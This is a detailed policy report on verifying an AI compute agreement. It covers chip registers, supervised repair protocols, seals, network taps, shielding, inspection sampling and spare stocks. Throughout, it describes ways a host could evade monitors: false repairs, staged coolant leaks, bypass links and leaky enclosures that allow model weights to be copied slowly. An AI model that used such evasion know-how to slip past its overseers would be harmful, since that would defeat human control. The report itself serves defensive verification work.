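In a plant that handles powders and liquids, MUF is rarely zero, because instruments have errors and some material sticks to pipes and filters. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, its accounts are uncertain by about 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. Inspectors have to judge whether the MUF is larger than measurement error would explain, and they rely on cameras and seals because the accounts alone cannot show whether material has been diverted.

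Chips are discrete and can be numbered, so they can be counted exactly, without measurement error. A better nuclear comparison is the fuel at an ordinary power station, which comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors count, with an expected MUF (material unaccounted for) of zero. Arms limitation treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, also limited countable objects. Under some of them, each side reported the number, types and locations of its treaty-limited weapons, and the other side checked the reports by satellite and through inspections that mostly needed only simple measurement.

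Clerical errors remain, such as an unscanned tray or a mistyped serial number. But inspectors can usually trace these to a particular event and correct them, unlike the random error of an instrument, so there is little reason to allow a permanent margin for missing chips. Even a margin of 0.1% would excuse the loss of 101 chips from the example site. If these were GB200 accelerators, they would equal about 250 H100s, nearly twice the number needed to complete a banned training run in three months. Setting a time limit for explaining each discrepancy would be safer than tolerating a certain number of missing chips.

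Chips are harder to account for than plutonium in one respect. Instruments can detect plutonium from its radiation even if its container is mislabeled, but a serial number doesn't prove a chip's identity unless the chip works well enough to attest to it.

Nuclear accounting also covers only what a state has declared, and numbering the items does not fix this. The IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. A chip register could likewise balance every month if the host had left 5,000 chips out of the first opening stock. Inspectors would have to check that first figure against sales records, which are scattered because Nvidia's chips reach customers directly or through server builders, distributors and many small resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* considers it infeasible to follow the paper trail of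 every chip and proposes tracing a random sample instead. The first register will probably be less certain than any of the monthly changes to it.

### Healthy chips that leave with the failed one

How many accelerators come out together depends on the design of the hardware:

- **Nvidia H100 servers** carry eight accelerators on one large baseboard. Each is on its own module, which a technician can detach.
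- **Nvidia GB200 NVL72 racks** have two boards in each tray, and each board holds two accelerators and a central processor. Nvidia kept four to a tray in the next generation, Rubin.
- **Google's Ironwood TPUs** sit four to a tray, with 64 in a rack.
- **Huawei's CloudMatrix 384** has eight Ascend 910C accelerators in each server and 32 in each of its 12 computing racks.

These layouts limit what a technician can swap, but the manufacturer's service terms determine whether it is a module, a board or the whole unit. The choice makes a large difference to the register, as the next table shows. It again assumes 120 failures a month, each in a different unit.

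| What the technician removes | Chips per unit | Chips leaving racks per month | Healthy chips among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 module | 1 | 120 | 0 |
| One board from a GB200 tray | 2 | 240 | 120 |
| A GB200 or Ironwood tray | 4 | 480 | 360 |
| An H100 baseboard or Ascend 910C server | 8 | 960 | 840 |

With four-chip trays, three quarters of the chips that leave their racks for repair are in working order. In GB200 hardware, 360 healthy chips equal about 900 H100s, seven times what that banned run would need. A repair shipment is therefore much more valuable to a cheat than it would be if it held only failed chips. A host could send out fewer working chips by replacing single boards on site, but its technicians would then have to open trays and mix chips from different trays, which would make the register harder to keep.

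### Counting by chip, tray or rack

The example site would have about 1,390 racks, 25,000 trays and 100,000 installed chips. An inspector could count the racks in a day or so, but a rack that looks full may have an empty tray inside. Counting trays would reveal the gap, and it suits repairs because they usually involve moving whole trays. However, a tray count would miss a chip swapped for another within the same tray. Only a chip-by-chip count would reveal that, and if a tray has no power, somebody has to open the case and read each chip's identifier.

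The register can combine the three while keeping the chip as the unit of account. Each chip's entry names its tray, and each tray's entry names its rack or shelf. As long as a tray's seal is intact, an inspector can account for its four chips by reading one label. Once someone breaks the seal, the inspectorate has to identify all four again.

The parties also have to agree on what counts as one chip. The GB200's accelerators and the Ascend 910C each combine two large pieces of silicon in one package. In 2025 Nvidia announced its Rubin rack as the NVL144, counting the pieces of silicon, and later renamed it the NVL72, counting the packages. If one party registered packages and another registered pieces of silicon, the second would report twice as many chips for identical hardware. Registering each package as one chip is simpler because nobody can separate the pieces and reuse them.

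### When the manufacturer returns different chips

A repaired tray may come back with the same label but different chips. Suppose the site sends out 100 four-chip trays, each with one failed chip, and the manufacturer replaces the failed chips and returns the trays. The site has shipped and received 400 chips, so its balance is unchanged, and a register that listed only trays would also show no change. But 100 of the returned chips are new to the site, and the 100 failed ones are still at the manufacturer.

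A register of chips records new chips as receipts, each with the manufacturer's record of its origin. Failed chips stay on the register as "at the manufacturer" until the inspectorate certifies their destruction, as the draft treaty's rule on broken chips would require, so the total rises by 100 in the meantime. At 120 failures a month, a manufacturer that destroyed nothing for a year would hold 1,440 broken chips from this site alone. Before a returned tray becomes a spare, someone should power it up so that all four chips can attest. The inspectorate should also check the chips' type, because faster replacements would raise the site's computing capacity without changing the number of chips.

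Manufacturers may also work from an exchange pool, sending the customer a different tray before repairing the original and passing it on to someone else. Three healthy chips from one host's cluster could then lawfully end up in another company's cluster, possibly in another country. If each site kept a separate register, the first would show three chips that never returned and the second would show three with no history. The manufacturer's repair centre therefore needs its own account, with the same balance equation, and all the accounts must use the same set of identifiers. If the repair centre is in a country outside the agreement, the inspectorate can no longer track the chips there, and the host might have to arrange repairs domestically.

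### American reporting rules and proposals for a central registry

The closest existing model comes from US export controls. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers them, created an authorisation called Data Center Validated End User. It let approved data centres abroad receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, they had to send BIS a record of their current inventory twice a year, with the dates the items arrived and the names of those who received them (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The regulation, BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, allowed transfers within a country only between approved sites of the same company. A data centre would apparently have needed some other permission to send a board to an outside repair shop in the same country.

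In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, a wider set of controls on chips and AI models, added more detailed guidelines, which CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* reproduces. Every 1 February and 1 August, a company would have to submit an account of the chips at each facility. The account would cover nearly all the terms of the balance equation: purchases, transfers, installed chips, chips not yet installed, and attrition from "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". The company would also have to keep records for five years, maintain a chain of custody in transit, take an inventory on receipt, report thefts and losses within 30 days, and dispose of old chips verifiably. But the account would list quantities and types of chips, with no mention of serial numbers, so it could balance even if individual chips were swapped. At the example site, 2,880 chips would leave their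 racks between reports.

The 2025 guidelines no longer apply. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but the rule was still in the regulations a year later, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. It is less clear whether the original 2024 reports are still required, because they predate that rule. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, reports that BIS removed the whole Data Center Validated End User framework at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the removal of "most of" the AI Diffusion Rule without discussing the framework. If Gayed is right, the twice-yearly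 inventory has lost its legal basis and can't safely be cited as current practice.

Under the November rule, chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient is a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. To use this exception, the firm that exports or transfers the chips has to file a different kind of report, which Gayed describes as monthly, with the first cycle starting on 1 December. BIS would learn about receipts from these reports, but not about chips that fail after they arrive.

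*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes a similar gap in BIS's older records, which add up shipments over time but do not show what is at a site now. It proposes a central registry of serial numbers and owners, which BIS could use to compare different companies' reports and to choose chips for random return. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had earlier suggested combining a registry with checks on where chips are. A purely American registry would have difficulty tracking re-exports, because BIS would depend on foreign governments and resellers for the data. An international agreement could require that cooperation. States may dislike disclosing where their chips are, but nearly all accepted this for nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

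A registry still needs independent evidence to support it. For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had worked with two colleagues to assess five ways of establishing a chip's location. They found that inventory management tools were not secure enough. Only physical inspection and ping-based location checks, which time the signals between a chip and trusted servers, met all their criteria, and pings were at least as cost-effective as inspection in their simulations. But a chip can answer a ping only when it is installed and connected, as almost 99% of the chips at the example site are. The other 1,228 chips, equal to about 3,000 H100s if they are GB200s, are on shelves, so inspectors would have to check them in person.

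## Carrying out a repair under supervision

Each entry in the chip register depends on evidence that a chip moved as described, and most moves at a working site are repairs. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) call for structured access protocols to stop anyone from passing off tampering as maintenance. They design monitoring devices for AI chips and the enclosures that protect them, but leave the protocols to a later project. The sequence below is one possible protocol for exchanging a four-chip tray, though nobody has yet tried it in an AI data centre.

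### From alarm to register entry

| Step | What the inspectorate sees | What the host may keep private | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fault alarm | A hash of the fault log | The log and the job that was running | Hash and time |
| 2. Remote reset | Whether the chips attest again | Diagnostic results | Time and outcome |
| 3. Removal of the server from the job | That the tray is out of service | Which job it left and which server took over | Time; the chips keep the status "installed" |
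| 4. Repair request | Rack position, chip identifiers, type of fault, parts needed | The detailed diagnosis | Request and reply |
| 5. Identity check of part and technician | The spare's label and seal; the technician's staff number and tools | The technician's name | Scan of the part, entry log |
| 6. Opening of the seal | The old seal's number and condition | Screens and neighbouring racks, behind covers | Photographs and video |
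| 7. Exchange | One tray comes out and another goes in | The contents of any drives | Video; provisional register entries for both trays |
| 8. Test | Pass or fail | Test software and performance figures | Result and time |
| 9. Identity check of the new part | Attestation from all four chips | Everything in the chips' memory | The signed replies |
| 10. Resealing | A new seal and the results of the rechecks | Screens and neighbouring racks, as before | Photographs, new seal number |
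| 11. Register entry | The new status of both trays | Nothing further | An entry that both sides sign |

The host's most urgent problem is solved by step 3, once a warm standby server has taken over. The remaining steps can take hours without delaying the run, as long as more standby servers are available. Many faults don't require anything beyond step 2.

The hash in step 1 is like the fingerprints that network taps make of traffic. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that the inspectorate check only a random sample of the fingerprinted data. Fault logs could work the same way, with the inspectorate reading only the logs it asks for. A host looking for an excuse to remove a tray could not write the log afterwards, because it would not match the fingerprint. The fingerprint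 shows when the host wrote the log, but it does not show whether the fault was real.

The repair request in step 4 should be binding. If inspectors attend only some repairs, a host that has made a false request could withdraw it after learning that they are coming. One remedy is to require the host to present every tray it names, even if it no longer wants the repair.

Some requests will have to cover several trays, for instance when a technician is looking for a bad link in an NVL72 backplane. The request could list every tray the technician might touch, and the inspectorate would then close the case tray by tray.

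The new tray needs two identity checks because a chip without power cannot attest. The check in step 5 relies on the label, the seal and unbroken custody since the chips last ran, while the check in step 9 relies on the keys inside the chips. Between the two checks, the tray has power but should not be connected to the rest of the cluster. If the tray fails the test or a chip's identity is wrong, the technician removes the tray and returns to step 5 with another spare.

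Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the data centre and of the devices they handle inside, including during maintenance. The rest of the design depends on this, because Cankaya does not expect seals or other anti-tamper features alone to withstand a highly capable state.

### Checks before the rack returns to work

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, treats maintenance as a deliberate departure from a validated operating state. Restoring that state after a repair requires functional tests, calibration and sometimes partial recommissioning, especially when the work has affected a protective system. In a monitored cluster, the equivalent systems are the seals, taps and shielding, and a typical repair disturbs at least one of them. A repair can also legitimately change the configuration, so inspectors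 should compare the rack with an approved plan rather than with an old photograph.

Most hardware replacements involve unplugging cables. A cluster's switches can report which device is on each port, and software can quickly compare this with the approved wiring plan. But the switches belong to the host and could give false reports, so someone still has to trace a random sample of cables by eye. If the agreement limits bandwidth between groups of chips, the cables that leave each group are the most important to check.

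Cankaya would keep the wiring of the network taps under continuous watch. After work near a tap, the parties could send agreed test data over the link and check that the tap produces the right hash. This would need little new equipment, since in Cankaya's design the host already recalculates the hashes to check that the tap leaks nothing. The simplest splitters, which copy the light to the tap, are just fused glass fibres that either side can examine under a microscope. A correct hash shows that the tap is reading its own link, but it cannot reveal another link that bypasses the tap.

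Shielding is meant to block such bypasses. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes a sheet-metal enclosure, with doors for maintenance, around each group of eight Blackwell racks. It also proposes power-line filters, sensors, and transmitters that drown out hidden signals with noise. To check an enclosure, an inspector switches on a transmitter inside it and measures how much of the signal gets out. Inspectors could repeat this test after every repair, once the door is shut.

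MIRI would tolerate an enclosure that leaks a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years to copy. Allowing small leaks makes an enclosure with doors more realistic. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost 0.1 to 0.5% of the price of the racks. However, the design comes from a three-week research project, and MIRI expects governments to build a prototype and try to defeat it before they trust it.

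Opening the enclosure door leaves a gap in the shielding. Pausing the other racks in the enclosure would make the gap harmless, but in a synchronous run it would stop the whole cluster. The parties would probably have to leave the racks running, limit how long the door stays open, and rely on the sensors while it is open.

Larger enclosures have to be opened more often. For an enclosure holding 576 chips in eight racks, chip replacements alone would require opening it about every 20 weeks in the low case (0.45% of chips a year) and once a week in the high case (about 9%). An enclosure around a single rack would be opened about every three years in the low case and every eight weeks in the high case. For security, Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to reopen an enclosure, and they suggest installing extra chips so that the hardware inside can keep working after a few failures. They expect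 this to be easier in an NVL72 rack than in the grid networks of Google's TPUs, where one failed chip complicates the routing for others. If a rack could do without two of its 18 trays, technicians could wait until a third had failed. In the high case, that would lengthen the interval from eight weeks to about 24, but it would mean keeping 11% of the rack in reserve.

### Looking for undeclared devices

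MIRI describes several levels of inspection. A visual check is quick and could cover most of the enclosures on a site. Opening a server can reveal hidden parts, such as an undeclared drive, but takes the server out of use. X-rays can show differences from a known good example. A destructive teardown is the most thorough, but taking ten racks apart would put about $40 million of hardware at risk, based on MIRI's figure of $4 million a rack.

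Repairs make some of these checks easier. A spare tray is idle before it is installed, so inspectors can open or x-ray it without stopping any work. A failed chip is a good candidate for a teardown because it has lost most of its value. Since the chip has been running in the cluster, the teardown may also reveal whether someone altered the hardware earlier. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests that inspectors pick chips at random by their identifiers, often at short notice, and have the operator produce them.

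Both MIRI papers give the same formula for the value of such samples. If a fraction *p* of the trays have been altered and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 300 checks, inspectors have a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of trays. In the high case of 9,000 replacement trays a year, that means checking one in 30. In the low case there are 450 trays, of which about five would be altered. Inspectors would need to check about 200 of them, nearly half, for a similar chance.

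The formula assumes that a check never misses an altered tray, which is optimistic for anything short of a teardown. Sampling is also weak against a cheat who needs to alter only one tray, since 300 checks among 9,000 trays would find it about 3% of the time. Random inspection is therefore much better at deterring large-scale tampering than at finding one well-hidden device, so the continuous sensors have to guard against that.

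The most demanding combination of these methods may not be practical yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an auditing framework whose top level includes short-notice inspections, destructive testing of samples and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework's designers judged that this level was not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

### Three ways to supervise

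An inspector could attend every repair, cameras could record the repairs for later review, or the host could do a week's repairs together. The choice depends heavily on the number of visits.

Parts other than chips also need repairs. In Meta's newer data, scaled to 100,000 chips, PCIe devices, switches, cables and drives cause about eight interruptions a day. Some interruptions need no visit, and some visits follow faults that never interrupted a run, so eight is only a rough guide to the number of daily visits for these parts. The table covers a site of that size. It assumes that inspectors work in pairs, that a visit takes one hour, including the rechecks, and that reviewing the video of one visit takes 20 minutes.

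| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Chip replacements per day | 1.2 | 25 |
| All visits per day, with other parts | 9 | 33 |
| Inspectors present: inspector-hours per day | 18 | 66 |
| Cameras: hours of review per day | 3 | 11 |
| Weekly window: hours of work for one crew | 63 | 231 |

#### Inspectors at every repair

An inspector who is present can stop a repair, ask to see something from another angle and respond to unforeseen situations. There is a precedent for keeping inspectors at a site for years. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that under the 1987 missile treaty 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But inspectors who watched each repair would see much more of the host's daily work than the Americans at Votkinsk, who watched trucks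 leaving the gate.

Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock takes about 11 people, if each works 1,600 hours a year. In the high case, with 33 hours of visits a day, a site would need at least two pairs on duty, or 22 people. One site could manage this, but ten sites would need at least 110 inspectors. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons enforces its convention worldwide with about 100 international civil servants, and the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. A single AI site would have about 3,300 visits a year in the low case and 12,000 in the high case, although watching a tray exchange is a much smaller job than inspecting a nuclear plant.

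Supervising repairs mostly requires the skills of a data-centre technician, so the inspectorate would not have to compete for senior machine-learning engineers to do it. That may make pay less of an obstacle to recruitment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues worry that inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while those engineers can earn $500,000 or more.

#### Cameras with later review

With cameras, the host can repair a rack at any hour without waiting for an inspector. Petrie and Aarne think the seals and round-the-clock cameras used in nuclear monitoring would be fairly simple to adapt, and data centres typically have cameras already. Cankaya wants to eliminate manual inspection where possible, to protect confidentiality and because it does not scale.

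If video of a repair is reviewed afterwards, the reviewer may discover a problem after the tray has left the site. The inspectorate could prevent this by keeping every removed part in a sealed store on site until somebody has reviewed the video. This would not delay training, because the replacement is already in the rack. A camera can still miss something behind a technician's back or inside a connector, so some repairs also need someone watching in person.

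#### Scheduled windows

If the host does its repairs at fixed times, a small team of inspectors can travel between sites. The rest of the week also becomes easier to monitor, because any door open outside those times counts as an alarm unless the host has declared an emergency. Operators of large particle accelerators already work in a similar way. *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (2016) recommends monitoring components and analysing the data so that operators can decide whether to stop for an unscheduled repair or run at reduced performance until the next scheduled one.

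With a weekly window, a failed tray would wait three and a half days on average. At any time, about 17 chips would be out of use waiting for repair in the low case and 345 in the high case, less than 0.4% of the cluster. The repair work is a larger difficulty, because the week's repairs in the high case would take one crew 231 hours. To finish in eight hours, the host would need 29 crews working at once, and inspectors would have to watch all of them. Daily windows with four or five crews would be more manageable.

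Weekly windows would also save only some door openings, because many of a week's repairs would be in different enclosures. The site would have about 174 enclosures of eight racks each. If failures were spread randomly among them, the 173 chip replacements in a high-case week would affect about 110 enclosures. In the low case, nearly every repair would be in a different enclosure.

#### A combination

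Cameras look like the best basis for supervising routine repairs, along with a hold on removed parts and inspectors at randomly chosen repairs. Suppose a host wanted to divert 13 trays, which hold enough GB200 accelerators to complete a banned training run in three months, and used a separate false repair for each. If inspectors attended one repair in ten, they would have about a 75% chance of being present for at least one of the 13. If they attended one in five, the chance would be about 95%. Their presence only helps if they would notice the deception and the host cannot predict which repairs they will attend. Work on the taps or the shielding is rarer and more sensitive, so it could wait for a scheduled window with inspectors present.

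Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed a database of 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. They recommend continuous monitoring for AI, with on-site inspection as a backstop. However, the data only show which methods negotiators chose, so they can't establish which method caught more violations.

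### What inspectors may see and touch

A host will worry that an inspector beside an open rack could copy secrets or sabotage the machine. The simplest safeguard is for the host's technicians to do all the handling while inspectors only watch. An inspector who never touches a tray cannot plant a device in it or be blamed if the tray later fails.

Inspectors also need very little information to supervise a repair. They need to see identifiers, seals, cables and the technician's hands, but not the model, the data or the computing job. Host staff can cover screens and neighbouring racks. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, other officials would review training code and data, with supervised access and logging. Keeping the two roles separate would limit what any one person could learn.

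A host can guard against spying by escorting inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that host representatives have continuously accompanied inspectors during decades of nuclear arms control. For secure computing sites run by the inspectorate, they suggest that a party the host trusts should also check people for storage devices as they leave. A similar check would suit a data centre. Baker and colleagues concede that bribery could defeat such measures, but point out that a host already runs this risk with its own staff.

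Mixed teams offer further protection. Cankaya suggests that the host could insist on inspectors from diverse backgrounds who watch each other, and MIRI proposes teams from several organisations. An inspector secretly working for one government would then have to deceive colleagues as well as the escort. The inspectorate benefits too, because a whole team is harder for a host to bribe or intimidate.

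A seal, camera or tap supplied by a rival state could itself contain a hidden transmitter, a risk that none of these measures addresses. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs that are the same for all parties, physical scans by the host, and teardowns of a random sample. For repairs, the inspectorate could deliver seals in batches and let the host choose which to use and which to take apart. Sensors can also be built to report very little. In Cankaya's design, those that monitor for suspicious radio signals or sounds send the inspectorate only an alarm.

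Inspectors are only allowed to watch, so they depend on the host's technicians to show them the right things. They should therefore be able to direct the work by asking a technician to turn a tray over, read out a label or unplug a cable again. If the technician refuses, the tray stays out of the cluster until the two sides have settled the matter.

Hosts may also fear that a hostile inspectorate would deliberately delay repairs. A deadline would limit this. If the inspectorate had not answered a repair request within, say, four hours, the host could carry out the repair on camera and keep the old part for inspection.

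### Emergencies

Staff cannot wait four hours to deal with some faults, such as a coolant leak. An NVL72 rack needs liquid coolant piped directly to its chips, and its 72 accelerators can give off about 86 kilowatts of heat at 1,200 watts each. If a pipe leaks, staff have to cut the power, close the valves and perhaps pull out trays before the liquid reaches other equipment. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors might be able to reach any site within 12 hours of an international airport, which is far too slow for a leak.

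The draft's exception for emergency transfers is a useful model. The party reports the transfer afterwards, and the treaty's technical body verifies the report. A similar rule could let anyone open an enclosure in an emergency without permission. Opening the door would set off an alarm, so the inspectorate would not depend on the host to report the entry.

The exception should cover only opening the rack and making it safe, not installing replacements or sending anything off site. Staff would put wet trays in a marked area in view of a camera and leave them there. If firefighters had to enter without an identity check and leave without a search, the inspectorate would need to count the chips soon afterwards. Valves and power switches outside the enclosure would let staff stop many leaks without opening the door.

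When inspectors arrive, they can look for physical evidence of the cause, such as a split hose, and compare it with pressure and temperature records. The rack should pass the same rechecks as after any other repair before it rejoins the cluster. A host could still stage a leak to get a door open, so the inspectorate should track how often each site declares an emergency and examine the damaged part each time.

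The amount of work that follows depends mostly on the cameras. If they kept running and no tray left the room, the chips that still work can attest over the network, and inspectors only have to handle the damaged trays. If the leak also knocked out the cameras, inspectors would have to check all 144 trays in an eight-rack enclosure by hand. At five minutes a tray, this would take one pair of inspectors 12 hours.

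## Spare parts: how many, where they are kept and what delay costs

A supervised repair takes about an hour at best and sometimes days, which is too long to hold up a training run. Large operators therefore keep warm standbys, which are working, powered servers that stay idle until another server fails and then replace it so the run can resume. They also hold a spare stock of uninstalled chips, trays and other parts for repairing the failed server.

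After a fault, the control software gives the faulty server's work to a standby, and training resumes within minutes. The broken server can wait in its rack for a technician and, if necessary, an inspector. Once repaired, it becomes a standby itself. A slow inspection therefore leaves fewer standbys, but training stops only if there are none left.

Without standbys, a training run under supervision would lose much of its time waiting for repairs. Suppose a run on 100,000 chips had to stop for five hours for each chip replacement, four for the inspectorate's answer and one for the work. In the low case of 450 replacements a year, the run would train for about 19 hours between stops and lose a fifth of its time. In the high case of 9,000, it would train for 58 minutes between stops and lose five sixths of its time.

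### Effective training time

Recovery takes time even with standby machines. Salpekar and colleagues timed each step at Meta. Without standbys, finding replacement machines took up to five minutes. Connecting the GPUs to one another took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds on 98,000. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with the usual 20 seconds. In total, recovery on about 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute recovery leaves 8 minutes for training, an effective training time of 44%. Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs had reached 95 to 97%.

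Meta's remedy is to divide the cluster into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group stops for repair. The others pause briefly and then carry on, and the repaired group later copies the current state of the model from a healthy one. Salpekar and colleagues tried this once at full scale, with 12 groups of 8,192 H100s in four buildings. They calculate that the whole cluster would stop for 3 minutes per failure and run with 11 of its 12 groups for another 7, which raises effective training time to 80%:

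(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%

The 3-minute figure seems to include improvements that Meta had not yet tested at full scale. In the trial, the cluster stopped for about 3 minutes when a group failed and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. Salpekar and colleagues traced 90 seconds of this stopped time to a power-smoothing feature and a software bug, and expect fixes to eliminate those 90 seconds. With the stop times measured in the trial, the same formula gives about 72%.

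The result also depends heavily on how often failures occur. The table applies the formula to the 18-minute interval and to the 50-minute interval that Meta's smaller job would suggest. Only the 44% and 80% in the first column are Meta's own figures.

| | Failure every 18 minutes | Failure every 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cluster stops for 10 minutes | 44% | 80% |
| Separate groups, 3-minute stop | 80% | 93% |
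| Separate groups, stops as measured in the trial | 72% | 90% |

Separate groups still need standbys, because the formula assumes that the failed group is complete again after 10 minutes. If the group had to wait five hours for a supervised repair, 8,192 GPUs would stand idle and the host would lose about 41,000 GPU-hours.

Recovery is easier on smaller clusters. Wan and colleagues report that warm standbys made recovery up to 10.87 times as fast in tests on 16,384 GPUs at ByteDance. A three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time on effective training, though standbys were only one of several improvements. Kim and colleagues measured a recovery on 64 A100s with a standby already partly set up. It took 88 seconds, including 53 seconds spent repeating lost work. They point out that operators often prefer to restart on the same hardware when it still works, which saves the standbys for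 faults that need a repair.

ByteDance's standby machines run self-tests before they join a job. In a monitored cluster, they should also have passed the inspectorate's checks by then. If a standby's chips have attested and its seals and cables are in order, it can take over without anyone asking permission.

### How many standbys a cluster needs

The faster a cluster recovers, the less extra capacity it needs. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job that needed 800 GPUs at the same time. The job required 20% extra capacity (160 GPUs) when recovery took 40 minutes, and 5% (40 GPUs) when it took 5 minutes.

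These percentages would be misleading for a large modern cluster. The simulation assumes a 1% chance of a GPU failure per hour, apparently for each GPU. That is similar to the rate on Delta if every error is treated as a failure, since a server there had an error every 67 hours on average. Meta's newer rate is about 0.001% per GPU per hour, hundreds of times lower. The simulation is more useful as a warning that extra minutes of recovery can cause large losses. An inspectorate should therefore avoid adding any step between the fault and the standby taking over.

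Commercial practice gives a better idea of how many spare servers to expect. SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator*, a tool from an American research firm for comparing the cost of rented clusters, reports that experienced providers with more than 4,000 GPUs keep 2 to 6% of their servers ready as replacements. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips in servers of eight would have 250 to 750 spare servers.

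Meta's data give a range of 29 to 80 interruptions a day. If every interruption put a server out of use and none were repaired, 250 standby servers would last three to nine days. They would last longer in practice, because many servers need only a restart. A pool of this size is probably large enough for daily repair windows, and for weekly ones if most faults clear without a repair.

A standby also has to be in the same building as the GPUs it would work with, or it would slow them down. Messages between GPUs in different buildings take 30 times as long to arrive as those within a rack, according to Salpekar and colleagues, so Meta keeps each group of GPUs within one building. One failure can also put many chips out of use (64 in SemiAnalysis' example). A host with NVL72 racks might want whole racks on standby, because a tray in another rack can't use the failed tray's fast links.

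Standby GPUs cost little compared with a stalled run. In SemiAnalysis' example, 4,096 GPUs from a good provider rent for about $5.4 million a month, or roughly $1.80 per GPU-hour. At that price, a 10-minute stop on 100,000 GPUs wastes about $30,000. Keeping 2,000 GPUs idle costs about $87,000 a day, so these standbys pay for themselves if they prevent three such stops a day.

### Sizing the spare stock

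The spare stock has to last until new parts arrive. The expected demand in that time is the number of chips *N*, multiplied by the annual replacement rate *r* and the waiting time *t* in years. Failures are irregular, so the host also needs a margin. If they are independent, the standard deviation of the demand is the square root of its expected value. A margin of three standard deviations gives:

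spare stock = *Nrt* + 3√(*Nrt*)

For 100,000 chips and a 14-day wait, as under the draft treaty's notice rule, the results are:

- Low case (0.45% a year): 17.3 + 3 × 4.2 = about 30 spares
- High case (9% a year): 345 + 3 × 18.6 = about 400 spares

A stock of this size would fall short during about one 14-day wait in 500. A mature cluster is more likely to need one or two thousand replacements a year, and the host would then need about 60 to 100 spares.

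Fourteen days may be too short, because it covers only the notice period. The wait is longer if the manufacturer has no parts available or the inspectorate checks each delivery for several days. The next table shows the effect of longer waits. Its last two columns assume that the technician replaces a whole four-chip tray for each failed chip, so the host needs as many spare trays as it would have needed single chips, and four times as many chips.

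| Waiting time | Spares, low case | Spares, high case | Chips in spare trays, low case | Chips in spare trays, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 | 40 | 20 | 160 |
| 14 days | 30 | 400 | 120 | 1,600 |
| 30 days | 55 | 820 | 220 | 3,280 |
| 90 days | 143 | 2,360 | 572 | 9,440 |

By the same formula, the 240 spare trays at the example site in the account of the chip register would cover a wait of about 50 days.

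The margin covers chance variation in failures but not a defective batch. Suppose a manufacturing defect affects a delivery of 5,000 chips and 10% of them fail within 14 days. If the chips are installed together in 1,250 trays and the failures are spread randomly, about 430 trays will contain at least one failed chip. In the low case, the host would need about 450 spare trays over the two weeks but would have only 30, which would run out within a day. In the high case, it would need about 775 and have 400, enough for a week.

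A permanent stock of spares large enough to cover the failure of many chips from one production batch would be mostly unused and tempting to divert. The agreement could instead allow extra deliveries at short notice when the failed chips come from the same batch, which the manufacturer's records can confirm. The host should also avoid filling its store from a single batch, since the spares might share the defect.

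Running out of spares is less serious than running out of standbys. Without spares, the site would lose the use of about 25 trays a day in the high case, or 0.1% of its chips. A 2% pool of standbys could cover that loss for 20 days if nothing else went wrong. In the low case, the pool would last more than a year.

Planning for spares is harder when the manufacturer stops making a chip. A host that plans to use the chip for three more years may have to buy all its spares at once. By the formula, that would be about 1,460 chips in the low case and 27,500 in the high case, not counting whole trays. An agreement could avoid such stockpiles by letting the host fit newer chips and counting them by computing capacity. The site might then have slightly fewer chips than before, but no more capacity.

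### Whether standbys and spares should count towards a limit

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets no fixed limit on how many chips a party may own. But Article VI would let the treaty's executive council cap the number of AI chips made each year, leaving room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly but not to stockpile. Other agreements might cap the chips or computing capacity at each site, and negotiators would then have to decide what counts toward the cap.

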